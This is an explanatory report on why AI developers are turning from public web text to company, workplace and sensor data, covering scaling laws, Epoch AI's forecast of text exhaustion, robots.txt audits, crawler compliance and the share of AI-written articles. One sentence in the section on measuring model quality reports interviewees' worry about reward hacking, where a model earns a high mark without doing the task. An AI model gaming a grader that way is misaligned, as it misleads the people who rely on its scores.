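# Why AI developers are turning from public web text to company, workplace and sensor data, and what this does to model quality

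## What training data is and what it means to run short of it

Training data is the material a machine-learning model learns from. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of it has been text copied from public web pages, such as news articles, encyclopaedia entries, forum threads and computer code. Developers now also buy companies' emails and chat logs, pay specialists to write exercises, record people at work, and collect video and machine readings. The usual explanation for this spending is that public text is running out, which combines several claims that need different evidence. Telling them apart requires a few technical terms.

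### How a language model learns from text

Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, count one token as 0.8 English words on average, so a news article of 1,000 words comes to about 1,250 tokens. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first phase of training and the one that uses the most text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make the token that came next more probable. Given the words "the ferry leaves at half past", a model early in pre-training spreads its probability over thousands of tokens. After training on enough timetables and novels, the model puts nearly all the probability on the hours of the clock.

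Post-training comes afterwards and uses far less data, chosen for a purpose. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) explains in the documentation of its V4 model that pre-training uses public and licensed data, while post-training relies on question-and-answer pairs produced by its research team. One pair might be a customer's complaint and a good reply to it.

In reinforcement learning, another form of post-training, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. The attempts take place in a training environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this trade for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe one that consists of a copy of Excel. The model has to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One such environment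 can support hundreds of tasks.

The border between the phases is not sharp. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a "mid-training" phase in which the company added agentic data, meaning records of multi-step work with tools, to improve the model's coding.

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A developer who holds 10 trillion unique tokens and runs three epochs trains on 30 trillion tokens. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) expresses this as D = U × N<sub>E</sub>, where D is total training tokens, U is unique tokens and N<sub>E</sub> is the number of epochs. Repetition can help when data is limited, but according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), another pass is counterproductive beyond a threshold that depends on the amount of data.

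### Why larger models have needed more text

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to divide it between a bigger model and more text, because the cost of training is roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out the best division by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results to a formula for the prediction error, or loss, of a model with N parameters that has trained on D tokens:

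L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

E is the error that no model can remove, because language is not fully predictable. The second term is the error from using too small a model, and the last is the error from training on too little text. Enlarging only the model reduces the second term but not the last. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should double the number of training tokens each time they double the number of parameters.

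The test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. An older model, Gopher, used the same amount of computing but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens, about one per parameter. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens, or about 16 trillion English words. Because the computing needed for training depends on parameters times tokens, a developer with a hundred times the computing power would want a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. The computing used for training has grown quickly, and the demand for text has grown with it, though more slowly.

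Twenty tokens per parameter is a guideline for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many developers exceed it on purpose, because a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on ten times the compute-optimal amount of text. The smaller of the two DeepSeek-V4 models is a more recent example, with 284 billion parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, more than 110 per parameter. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter. Both models activate only a small fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the comparison with Chinchilla is loose. DeepSeek says its whole collection is a little over 32 trillion tokens, so it seems to have trained each model on about one pass through everything it had prepared.

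### Four meanings of "running out"

A page of text used to train one model can still be used to train the next. When people in the industry say that data is running out, they may therefore mean any of four things.

People who say training data is running short may mean that developers have used up the total stock, so that the largest training runs already take in nearly all usable public text. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading researchers have said publicly that the pool of high-quality human text is exhausted, a state they call "peak data". Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) summarises an investigation in which brokers used the same claim as a sales pitch, telling companies that public data was exhausted while asking them to sell their internal files. Testing the claim requires estimates of the stock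 and of the size of the largest training sets. Villalobos and colleagues estimated both and expected the largest training sets to match the stock between 2026 and 2032. But Stanford HAI points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training sets for several of their largest models, so outsiders have to guess it.

A different claim is that the text exists but its owners have closed access to it. Quartz notes that Reddit charges millions of dollars for automated access, the New York Times has sued, and publishers block the programs that copy their pages. Researchers can test this claim by returning to the same sites every year and recording what a crawler may still fetch. Developers can relieve this kind of shortage by paying for access, as Amazon did when it licensed New York Times content in May 2025. The shortage also affects developers unevenly, since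 one that copied a site before it closed may still have the copy.

The complaint may instead be that the remaining text is plentiful but repetitive, machine-made or worthless. Token counts cannot settle this, because two collections of equal length can differ in coverage, duplication and relevance, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out. The evidence has to come from samples of web pages, sorted by who or what wrote them, and from experiments that train similar models on differently filtered text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports such experiments, which researchers at Apple ran with more than 500 models. They ranked web documents by their similarity to test questions and then varied how much of the ranking they kept. At a small computing budget, models did best on the top 3 per cent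 of the text. At a budget a thousand times larger, which lay beyond the range of the main runs, the best share was about 30 per cent. Text that is not worth including for a small model can therefore be worth including for a large one, so any estimate of how much "good" text remains depends on the model that will use it.

The last claim is that public text, however plentiful, does not teach models to carry out a job over many steps, which is the skill developers now want. The web has many finished reports but far fewer of the rejected drafts, mislaid attachments and follow-up messages that produced them. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that do delegated office and software work. Such work depends on related files and the results of earlier actions, and it may stay open after delivery because somebody still has to approve it. The survey cites a test in which an agent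 has to send a text message on a phone, and passes only if the phone's database records the right message. A model trained on every published guide to texting could still fail. To test the claim, researchers would compare two otherwise identical copies of a model, only one of which was trained on work data, on jobs new to both. No company has published such a comparison for real-world company data, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting from October.

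These claims can be true or false independently of one another. A laboratory that buys a defunct company's email might have exhausted the web, lost access to parts of it, become dissatisfied with its quality, or wanted data that was never on it. Reports of such purchases show that developers expect the data to be worth the price, but not which of these reasons applies.

### Five kinds of new data

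Company records are a firm's internal emails, chats, tickets, documents, code and meeting recordings. The archive of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, which Google bought in 2026, contains 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, according to Newsroom America's summary. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought private messages were unlikely to be used at scale, because of legal problems and scattered ownership. Buyers that have explained their purpose mostly use the records for post-training. Surge AI, a data supplier, buys such archives to build environments in which models practise tasks, and Gizmodo describes the same use for the chat logs of failed start-ups.

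One company's files cannot supply as much text as the web. If an email averages 250 tokens and a chat message 20, which are generous guesses, the Spirit archive comes to 35 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train its larger model. All private text together might be enough. Quartz reports an estimate that 100 million people, each contributing their data from five online platforms, would supply 450 trillion tokens, but nobody has assembled anything like that.

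Recorded work is data captured while people do their jobs. A typical example is a screen recording of an insurance clerk settling a claim, with every click and keystroke logged. Such a recording includes the steps between messages, which an email archive leaves out. Recorded work is also most naturally used in post-training, where a successful recording can serve as a worked example for the model to imitate.

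Expert-made tasks are exercises that specialists write for models, along with a way to grade the answers. Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* describes companies that hire experts in medicine, law and software engineering and build imitations of programs such as Salesforce and Excel. A lawyer might supply a contract with a hidden contradiction and a checklist for grading the model's answer. Developers use these tasks almost entirely in post-training. The tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees.

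Software can also generate such exercises. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the model of the same name, describes a process in which AI agents plan an imaginary workspace, fill it with files and databases, and then write tasks to suit it, producing thousands of environments. Companies disagree about whether invented workplaces are good enough. Ali Ansari, whose company sells laboratories a mock holding company for agents to practise in, told Forbes that accurate testing requires the noise of real workplaces (reproduced in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*).

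Video and robot data record physical tasks. Examples are footage from a camera on the forehead of somebody folding laundry and the logged movements of a robot arm. Lorica (2026) observes in *Something changed in how AI gets fed* that this data was scarce from the start, because text and images piled up for decades before anyone trained a model on them, while robots had no comparable store of physical experience. One project he cites turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of data in a format that robots can use. Most of this material is used to pre-train models that control robots, as web text is used to pre-train chatbots.

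Sensor readings are measurements that devices take automatically, such as temperature, vibration, position or heart rate. Developers mostly use them to pre-train separate, specialised models. Villalobos and colleagues left scientific measurements out of their forecast because nobody had shown that they help language models. Companies usually have enough sensor data, but it can contain errors that nobody has noticed. Quartz reported that a large computer manufacturer had collected status reports from its machines for seven years without looking at them. When a data firm examined them, it found that two of the 70 fields had been wrong the whole time.

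### What counts as a better model

"Model quality" can mean three different measurements, and new data may improve one while worsening another.

The oldest measure of model quality is prediction error on held-out text, which developers keep out of training. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half scores 0.69 and a quarter scores 1.39, so lower is better. This error is the L in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. It is easy to compute and allows exact comparisons, but a model with a low error on web pages may still do poor work.

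Scores on realistic tasks come closer to what buyers want. *OccuBench* (2026) places an agent in a simulated professional setting, where it manages something such as a patient queue or a stock of hotel rooms, typically with five software tools. A grader then checks the record of its actions against a list of criteria. The weak points are the simulation, which a language model generates, and the grading. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high mark without doing the task.

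Reliability on cases unlike the training data is harder to measure, because someone has to find cases that are truly different. An agent trained on an airline's support tickets might be tested on a hospital's. When the Apple researchers chose pre-training text for its resemblance to standard tests, the models did best on those tests but lost some of their broader ability. When they chose text that resembled 39 other, more varied tests, the models remained competitive on the standard ones. Company archives and workplace recordings reflect the habits of particular firms, so testing a model only on work from similar firms could show a gain and miss a loss elsewhere.

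## Forecasts of when public text will be used up

The most detailed forecast comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who published it in 2022 and revised it in 2024. They estimated how much usable text the public web holds and how much text the largest models train on, then projected when the two amounts will be equal. Their central estimate is 2028. Some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of two or more, but the calculation is simple enough to redo with different ones.

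### How much usable text the web holds

Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues used the size of Google's index as a stand-in. They estimated it by looking up how many results Google reports for each of 100 words, from common to rare. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of web text, and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, the index has about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words had a median of 250 billion and a 95 per cent range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Google's ordinary search page would have given a much lower figure, because its counts were about half those in the data feed the researchers used.

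The next input was the length of a page. In Common Crawl, a free archive of copied web pages, the plain text on an average page grew from about 6,100 bytes in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021, and the researchers settled on 7,000. A token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying the central values gives

stock = pages × bytes per page × tokens per byte = 250 billion × 7,000 × 1/4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The published estimate of 510 trillion tokens is higher because Villalobos and colleagues ran a simulation that drew each input at random from its range and took the median result. Their range for bytes per token is two to five, mostly below four, which probably explains the difference. The 95 per cent range for the whole stock is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens.

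Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of the deduplicated text without making their models much worse. In one experiment they relied on, researchers got the best results after cutting a web crawl to a tenth of its size. Adding back the rest seemed to give no benefit over repeating the best tenth.

Training on the same text more than once raises the total again. Earlier experiments put the largest possible gain at three to 15 times the original amount. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to five because a 15-fold gain would take far more passes through the text than the one to four that developers typically make.

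Taking the middle of each range, about a fifth of the web's 510 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion, are distinct tokens of good text. Counting repeated training on the same text multiplies this by four, to about 400 trillion. This is the effective stock that the paper gives for the point when text runs out, though Epoch's own summary of the paper puts it at around 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The two adjustments almost cancel, so the effective stock is close to the raw count, but about three quarters of it comes from reusing text.

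As a check, the researchers also estimated the stock of text from how much internet users upload. They put uploads in 2024 at between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens, and adding up the output of earlier years gives about 3,100 trillion. Because that total includes text that search engines cannot reach, they treated it as an upper bound on the indexed web.

New pages add little to the supply of public text. Google's index stayed roughly the same size for a decade, possibly because pages vanish about as fast as people write them. Studies of broken links find that 2 to 16 per cent of links stop working each year. Villalobos and colleagues therefore assumed that the supply grows by 0 to 10 per cent a year.

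### How fast training sets grow

Training sets have grown much faster. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that the number of tokens in a training set multiplied by about 2.4 each year. The largest sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Continuing the trend from there gives

D<sub>H</sub>(y) = 10 trillion × 2.4<sup>(y − 2024)</sup>

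which comes to 58 trillion tokens in 2026, 330 trillion in 2028 and 800 trillion in 2029. The line crosses a stock of 400 trillion early in 2028.

A trend can break, so the researchers made another projection from computing power. At six operations per parameter per token, a run takes C = 6 × N × D operations in total. The compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter makes N equal to D/20, so C = 6D²/20, and solving for D gives

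D = √(20/6 × C).

For C, the researchers used a forecast of the largest training run that developers could carry out each year. This forecast follows the historical trend closely until about 2030, then slows because of limits on chips, electricity and money. The final forecast gives the two projections equal weight.

Epoch's median forecast is that public text will be used up in 2028, when the largest training run would take about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations. Putting that number into the formula gives 408 trillion tokens, which matches the stock of public text. The 80 per cent range runs from 2026 to 2032.

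Public text runs out sooner if developers overtrain, which means using more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. At five times that ratio, a training run with the same amount of computation uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. The stock would then run out a year earlier, when training runs reach about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. At a hundred times the usual ratio, it would have run out in 2025.

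### Why the forecast moved by four years

The 2022 version was much more pessimistic. Villalobos and colleagues predicted that high-quality text would be used up by 2024, and they counted only about 10 trillion tokens of it. They defined high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web pages and material that editors had already selected, such as books and scientific papers. According to *Will We Have Enough Data?*, a summary of that version, lower-quality text from social media posts, transcribed speech and raw web crawls could delay the shortage until between 2030 and 2040.

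Two experimental findings raised the estimate, although the web had hardly grown in the meantime. Other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than selected collections, which made the estimated stock of good text about five times as large. Experiments also showed that models could train on the same text more than once without much harm, which added another factor of two to five. Together, these findings raise 10 trillion tokens to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure.

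The first forecast failed as a prediction of a bottleneck, since 2024 passed without halting progress. Extra supply postpones the date only briefly when demand grows exponentially. The estimated stock was about 30 times as large in the second version, but the date moved by only four years. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock delays exhaustion by less than ten months.

The forecast date therefore depends heavily on how fast demand grows. If training sets grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year, the low end of the estimated historical range, the largest would reach 400 trillion tokens around 2030. If they triple each year, the high end, they would reach it in 2027. The date also depends on the estimated stock of text, and changing that from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens moves the date from 2026 to 2029. All of these dates assume that developers keep enlarging their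 training sets at a steady rate, which they would stop doing if they found a cheaper way to improve their models.

Progress would slow rather than stop once developers had used all the public text, because they could keep enlarging their models on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with 300 trillion tokens, this would eventually improve models as much as a hundredfold increase in computing with unlimited text. It would require between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing and would sustain a declining rate of progress for another three to six years. Fortune (2024) quoted Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers, as saying that developers face a "serious bottleneck" because they can no longer scale up their models efficiently once they run short of data.

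### The forecast at the end of 2026

December 2026 falls within the range Epoch forecast, and Epoch does not seem to have revised that forecast since June 2024. Some newer figures allow a partial test of it.

Epoch's historical trend implies a training set of about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. DeepSeek, which still publishes the figure, trained the larger of its V4 models on 33 trillion, a little over half as much. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024, so the largest sets disclosed by these two companies grew by about 1.5 times a year, though two companies are a poor sample. Epoch now tracks more than 3,700 models in a database that Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* draws on, but outsiders cannot refit the trend for the largest models while their developers keep dataset sizes secret.

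Computing power gives an indirect measure of how soon public text will run out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pre-training error of the company's models since 2023 in reply to similar figures from OpenAI. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) is about how laboratories might agree to slow down rather than data supply, but one disclosure is relevant. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that set new performance records.

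Under Epoch's formula, this corresponds to √(20/6 × 10<sup>26</sup>), or about 18 trillion tokens, which is less than a twentieth of the effective stock and under a third of what the historical trend implies for 2026.

The 18 trillion is a maximum only for a compute-optimal model. A model overtrained to ten times the usual number of tokens per parameter, as the larger Llama 3 was, would use 58 trillion tokens for the same computing. Post-training lowers the maximum, because the operations used for it do not process web text. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the 10<sup>26</sup> figure includes post-training. If half of the operations went into that phase, the 18 trillion would fall to 13 trillion.

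The word "most" is a further caveat. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded the limit. He assumes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for Fable 5.0 and guesses about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> for the bigger model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. These are one outsider's guesses, but the table applies the formula to them to show how many tokens each of these larger runs would use.

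| Training operations | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 tokens per parameter | 200 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> (upper limit for most 2026 Claude models) | 18 trillion | 41 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> (supposed for Fable 5.0) | 32 trillion | 71 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> (guessed for the next large model) | 71 trillion | 158 trillion | 224 trillion |

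None of these runs reaches 300 trillion tokens. The largest would use each of the roughly 100 trillion good, distinct tokens about twice. The stock would run out on schedule only if a developer carried out a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations in 2028. A developer whose largest run was 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the end of 2026 would reach that size early in 2029 if its largest run grew tenfold every year, or at the end of 2032 if it grew by a factor of a little under 2.4 every year. Epoch's median of 2028 now looks too early, at least for Anthropic, though the later part of its range remains possible. Another developer may be using far more computing than Anthropic without saying so.

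Models trained in smaller runs have not been weaker. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's pre-training error stayed at 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. The error then fell to 0.250 for a model released in April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for a model that Anthropic had not released by December. Any shortage of public text has not stopped models from getting better at predicting text.

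Kaplan's explanation is that rapid improvements in algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability. He still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource for research, but much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, according to 机器之心. The three Sonnet models had the same pre-training error, but their scores on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.5, which shows what reinforcement learning can add. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training error than its o3 model but scored 137 on the same index, against 149 for o3. Radar Digital notes that the two companies measure pre-training error on different text and that Anthropic tested the models in different configurations, so small differences between companies mean little. The pattern within each company is stronger evidence.

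Epoch's projection leaves out this kind of progress. Villalobos and colleagues noted that better training methods were cutting the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and thought this might offset a shortage of text. But the 2028 date assumes that developers use additional computing for larger pre-training runs, with the proportion of text to model size that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Developers that use it for post-training need less new web text and more tasks for models to practise on.

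### The "peak data" statements

Several prominent people have nevertheless said that the text is already used up. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist for most of its history, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data", and he compared data to fossil fuel. In that role he had seen how much of the web a leading developer used, but he gave no figures. He also had some stake in the claim, because by then he ran a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which was looking for alternatives to larger pre-training.

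Elon Musk went further in January 2025, saying in a conversation streamed on X that AI companies had used up essentially all human knowledge during the previous year. That claim is far too broad, although Musk owns the developer of the Grok models and could have known what went into them. Epoch's raw count of the public web was more than 30 times the size of Llama 3's training set, and that count left out everything people had never put online.

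Neema Raphael, the chief data officer of Goldman Sachs, said on the bank's podcast in 2025 that AI had already run out of data. Raphael manages a large company's records and does not train leading models, so he was repeating what others had said about the web. He also said that companies hold a great deal of information that AI developers have not used, which he knows about directly.

Villalobos and colleagues report that in 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall the scaling of AI systems at 10 per cent.

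An experienced researcher who says the data is finished may be counting something different from Epoch, whose formula suggests that models have used a small part of it. Epoch started from Google's index, which no other company can download. Developers can download Common Crawl, and Villalobos and colleagues put its raw size at 130 trillion tokens. If 10 to 40 per cent of that is good enough to use, the archive holds between 13 trillion and 52 trillion useful tokens. Llama 3's 15 trillion and DeepSeek's 33 trillion both fall within this range, although they include material from other sources. A developer that relies on Common Crawl could well have used nearly all of its useful text once. To get the rest of the indexed web, it would need its own crawler and the cooperation of site owners, many of whom have been blocking crawlers.

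On this reading, "peak data" describes the supply of easily collected text reasonably well but the total supply of text poorly. This reading also explains why a developer might start buying data years before the date Epoch forecasts.

### Text that was never on the public web

The usual reply to claims of peak data is that most data was never on the public web, a point Raphael also makes. Villalobos and colleagues tried to measure part of this data by counting messages in private chat applications and text on platforms that search engines mostly cannot index, such as Facebook, Instagram and Twitter.

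For the platforms, the researchers estimated the text on each one and divided it by the platform's share of web traffic, which assumes that all websites hold the same amount of text per visit. Facebook's 3 billion users each make about one post and five comments a month, or about 100 trillion tokens over a decade. Since Facebook receives 3.6 per cent of web traffic, this implies about 3,000 trillion tokens for the whole web. The same method gives a total of 580 trillion from Instagram's figures and 140 trillion from Reddit's, so the estimate can be trusted only to within a factor of ten or so. The researchers' average was 760 trillion.

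One estimate of the text in messages starts from the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020 and a sample averaging 5.66 words per message. It converts those words to 4.5 tokens, which appears to be a mistake, since at 0.8 words per token they make about seven. Correcting this raises the yearly total from 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion. Either way, the stock built up over several years exceeds 1,000 trillion tokens.

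Platforms and private messages each hold about a quadrillion tokens of text. Adding these to a high estimate of the indexed web gives a total of up to 3 quadrillion. The reply to the peak-data claim is therefore right that there is more text behind logins and in private chats than on open pages. But Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using all of this extra text would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast in their model. If demand has slowed as much as Anthropic's figures suggest, the extra text would last longer, but developers would also need it less.

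Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers would get much of this text, for three reasons. Training on it would seriously violate the privacy of people who never expected their messages to be used this way, and would probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are also probably worse training material than ordinary web pages. And the text belongs to several competing companies, so no single training run could combine it all. Divided ownership is less of an obstacle for a developer that owns a large platform, such as Meta, but even Meta has only its own share of the text.

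The privacy objection has turned out to be weaker for company text than the researchers expected. A company can sell its internal correspondence in a single transaction, as Spirit Airlines' sale to Google showed, whereas nobody can sell the private messages of a billion individuals. Epoch's totals also leave out most of what such a company could sell, including workplace chats, documents and code. They include a rough estimate for email of 625 trillion tokens a year, which assumes that one message in ten is unique and contains 50 words. That estimate does not separate business email from personal email.

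Paying people to write new text would avoid these problems but cost too much at this scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about the size of Common Crawl. The wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

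## Measurements of how much web text is still open and human-written

Epoch's forecast starts from an estimate of how much text the web holds. Other researchers have examined websites to measure how much text crawlers may still copy and how much of it people wrote.

### How much text has closed

A site owner uses robots.txt, a text file at the root of the site, to tell crawlers what they may copy. Two lines are enough to tell a crawler to stay away from the whole site. The first names the crawler, such as GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to gather training text, and the second disallows every page. The file is a request that nothing technical enforces. Many sites also have terms of service that forbid copying the text or using it to train AI.

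For the Data Provenance Initiative's audit *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined both kinds of rule for about 14,000 web domains. They took the domains from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open collections of filtered web text that developers often train on. Their "head" sample combined the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each collection, which came to 3,950 after removing overlaps. They also drew 10,000 domains at random from the ten million that appear in all three. They used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to retrieve monthly copies of each domain's rules from January 2016 to April 2024.

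The researchers counted a domain's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt banned the crawlers of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive from the whole site. The restricted share of the three collections rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent in April 2024. In the head sample it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, depending on the collection. News sites added restrictions fastest, and by April 2024 nearly 45 per cent of their tokens in the head sample were restricted, up from 3 per cent a year earlier.

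These figures count a ban on any one of the seven, so they overstate what a single developer lost. Among C4's largest domains, sites that banned OpenAI held 25.9 per cent of the tokens, compared with 13.3 per cent for sites that banned Anthropic, 9.8 per cent for Google's AI crawler and 4.1 per cent for Meta.

Longpre and colleagues used software to classify sites' terms of service and found that 45 per cent of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms restrict crawling, compared with 5 per cent closed by robots.txt. They also found that a site's terms and its robots.txt often contradict each other, and that most crawlers ignore the terms. How much of C4 has closed therefore depends on which rule a developer considers binding.

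*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covered more sites than the 2024 audit, using the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites. Of these sites, 10.6 per cent had an outright ban on GPTBot, 9.1 per cent on Anthropic's ClaudeBot and 9.5 per cent on Common Crawl's crawler. About 4 per cent banned even Google's search crawler, which gives an idea of how many sites want no crawlers at all. Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2 per cent banned GPTBot. These are shares of websites, whereas the 2024 audit measured shares of tokens, so the two sets of figures do not form a trend.

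The growth in bans seems to have slowed. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarises an earlier study of popular sites, which found that rules against AI crawlers surged and then grew more slowly, while a small but increasing number of sites invited the crawlers in. Site owners can also now state separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training, using a robots.txt line introduced by Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites.

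News outlets that close to AI crawlers tend to be those rated more reliable. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched 3,668 news outlets to ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades the press. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4 per cent barred GPTBot, compared with 3.7 per cent of those rated low. In FineWeb, another filtered collection drawn from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46 per cent in the 2020 release to 0.26 per cent in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that the bans caused the fall, and news is a tiny part of FineWeb.

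### Whether crawlers obey

A robots.txt ban affects only developers that respect it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers obeyed such bans on a busy website at Duke University. Every two weeks they replaced the site's robots.txt with a stricter one, and the last version banned all but eight crawlers, most of them from search engines. A crawler that obeyed the full ban would request only the robots.txt file, so the researchers scored each crawler by the share of its requests that went to that file.

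GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazon's crawler all scored 100 per cent for compliance. PerplexityBot, from the AI search company Perplexity, scored 20 per cent, and ByteDance's Bytespider scored 3 per cent. Neither company had promised to comply. When the file allowed access to only one folder, ClaudeBot and Amazon's crawler again scored 100 per cent and PerplexityBot scored 90 per cent, but only 31 per cent of GPTBot's requests followed the rules. Across all kinds of crawler, compliance fell as the rules became stricter.

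The experiment covered a single site and could score only crawlers that identified themselves. Automated browsers, which load pages as a person's browser would, scored 1 per cent under the full ban, and the logs do not show who ran them. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had banned its declared crawler.

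The best-known American developers lose the most from robots.txt because site owners ban them most often and their named crawlers comply. They may still obtain some of the text indirectly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a site may ban GPTBot but allow ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks for them. The fetched text then appears in conversations, which a company could use for training.

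### How much of the web AI has written

Researchers use detectors, programs trained to recognise the word choices and rhythms of language models, to estimate the share of text written by AI. A detector can flag a human's work as AI (a false positive) or miss text that AI wrote (a false negative).

The most quoted figure comes from *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, published in October 2025 by the marketing agency Graphite. Graphite split each article into 500-word chunks, ran Surfer's AI detector on each one, and labelled the article AI-generated if the detector classified more than half of the text as machine-written. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of articles published before ChatGPT's release and missed 0.6 per cent of the articles Graphite generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

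Graphite has since replaced that study with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which averages the results of three detectors and covers 55,400 English articles published up to March 2026. The AI share reached 36 per cent within a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 49.6 per cent in early 2025, and has stayed near 50 per cent since then. On about 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, the detectors had false-positive rates of 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. To measure how often the detectors missed AI text, Graphite had three recent models write 2,000 articles each from summaries of older articles. The detectors missed 2 per cent or fewer on average.

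A simple formula converts the flagged share into an estimate of the true one:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of AI text caught − false-positive rate)

Correcting for Graphite's error rates leaves a flagged share of 50 per cent at about 50 per cent. Those rates may be too low, because Graphite generated all its test articles in the same plain way. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested detectors on passages in which models imitated particular authors. The detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent of them, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. If detectors missed a tenth of the AI articles on the web, Graphite's 50 per cent would become about 55 per cent.

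The choice of pages affects the result far more than these errors do. Graphite counted only articles and lists that have a publication date and the hidden markup that identifies an article to search engines. This leaves out shops, forums and most reference pages, and probably over-represents commercial publishers who write for search traffic. Graphite's figure also describes pages newly published each quarter, while a crawler collects old and new pages together.

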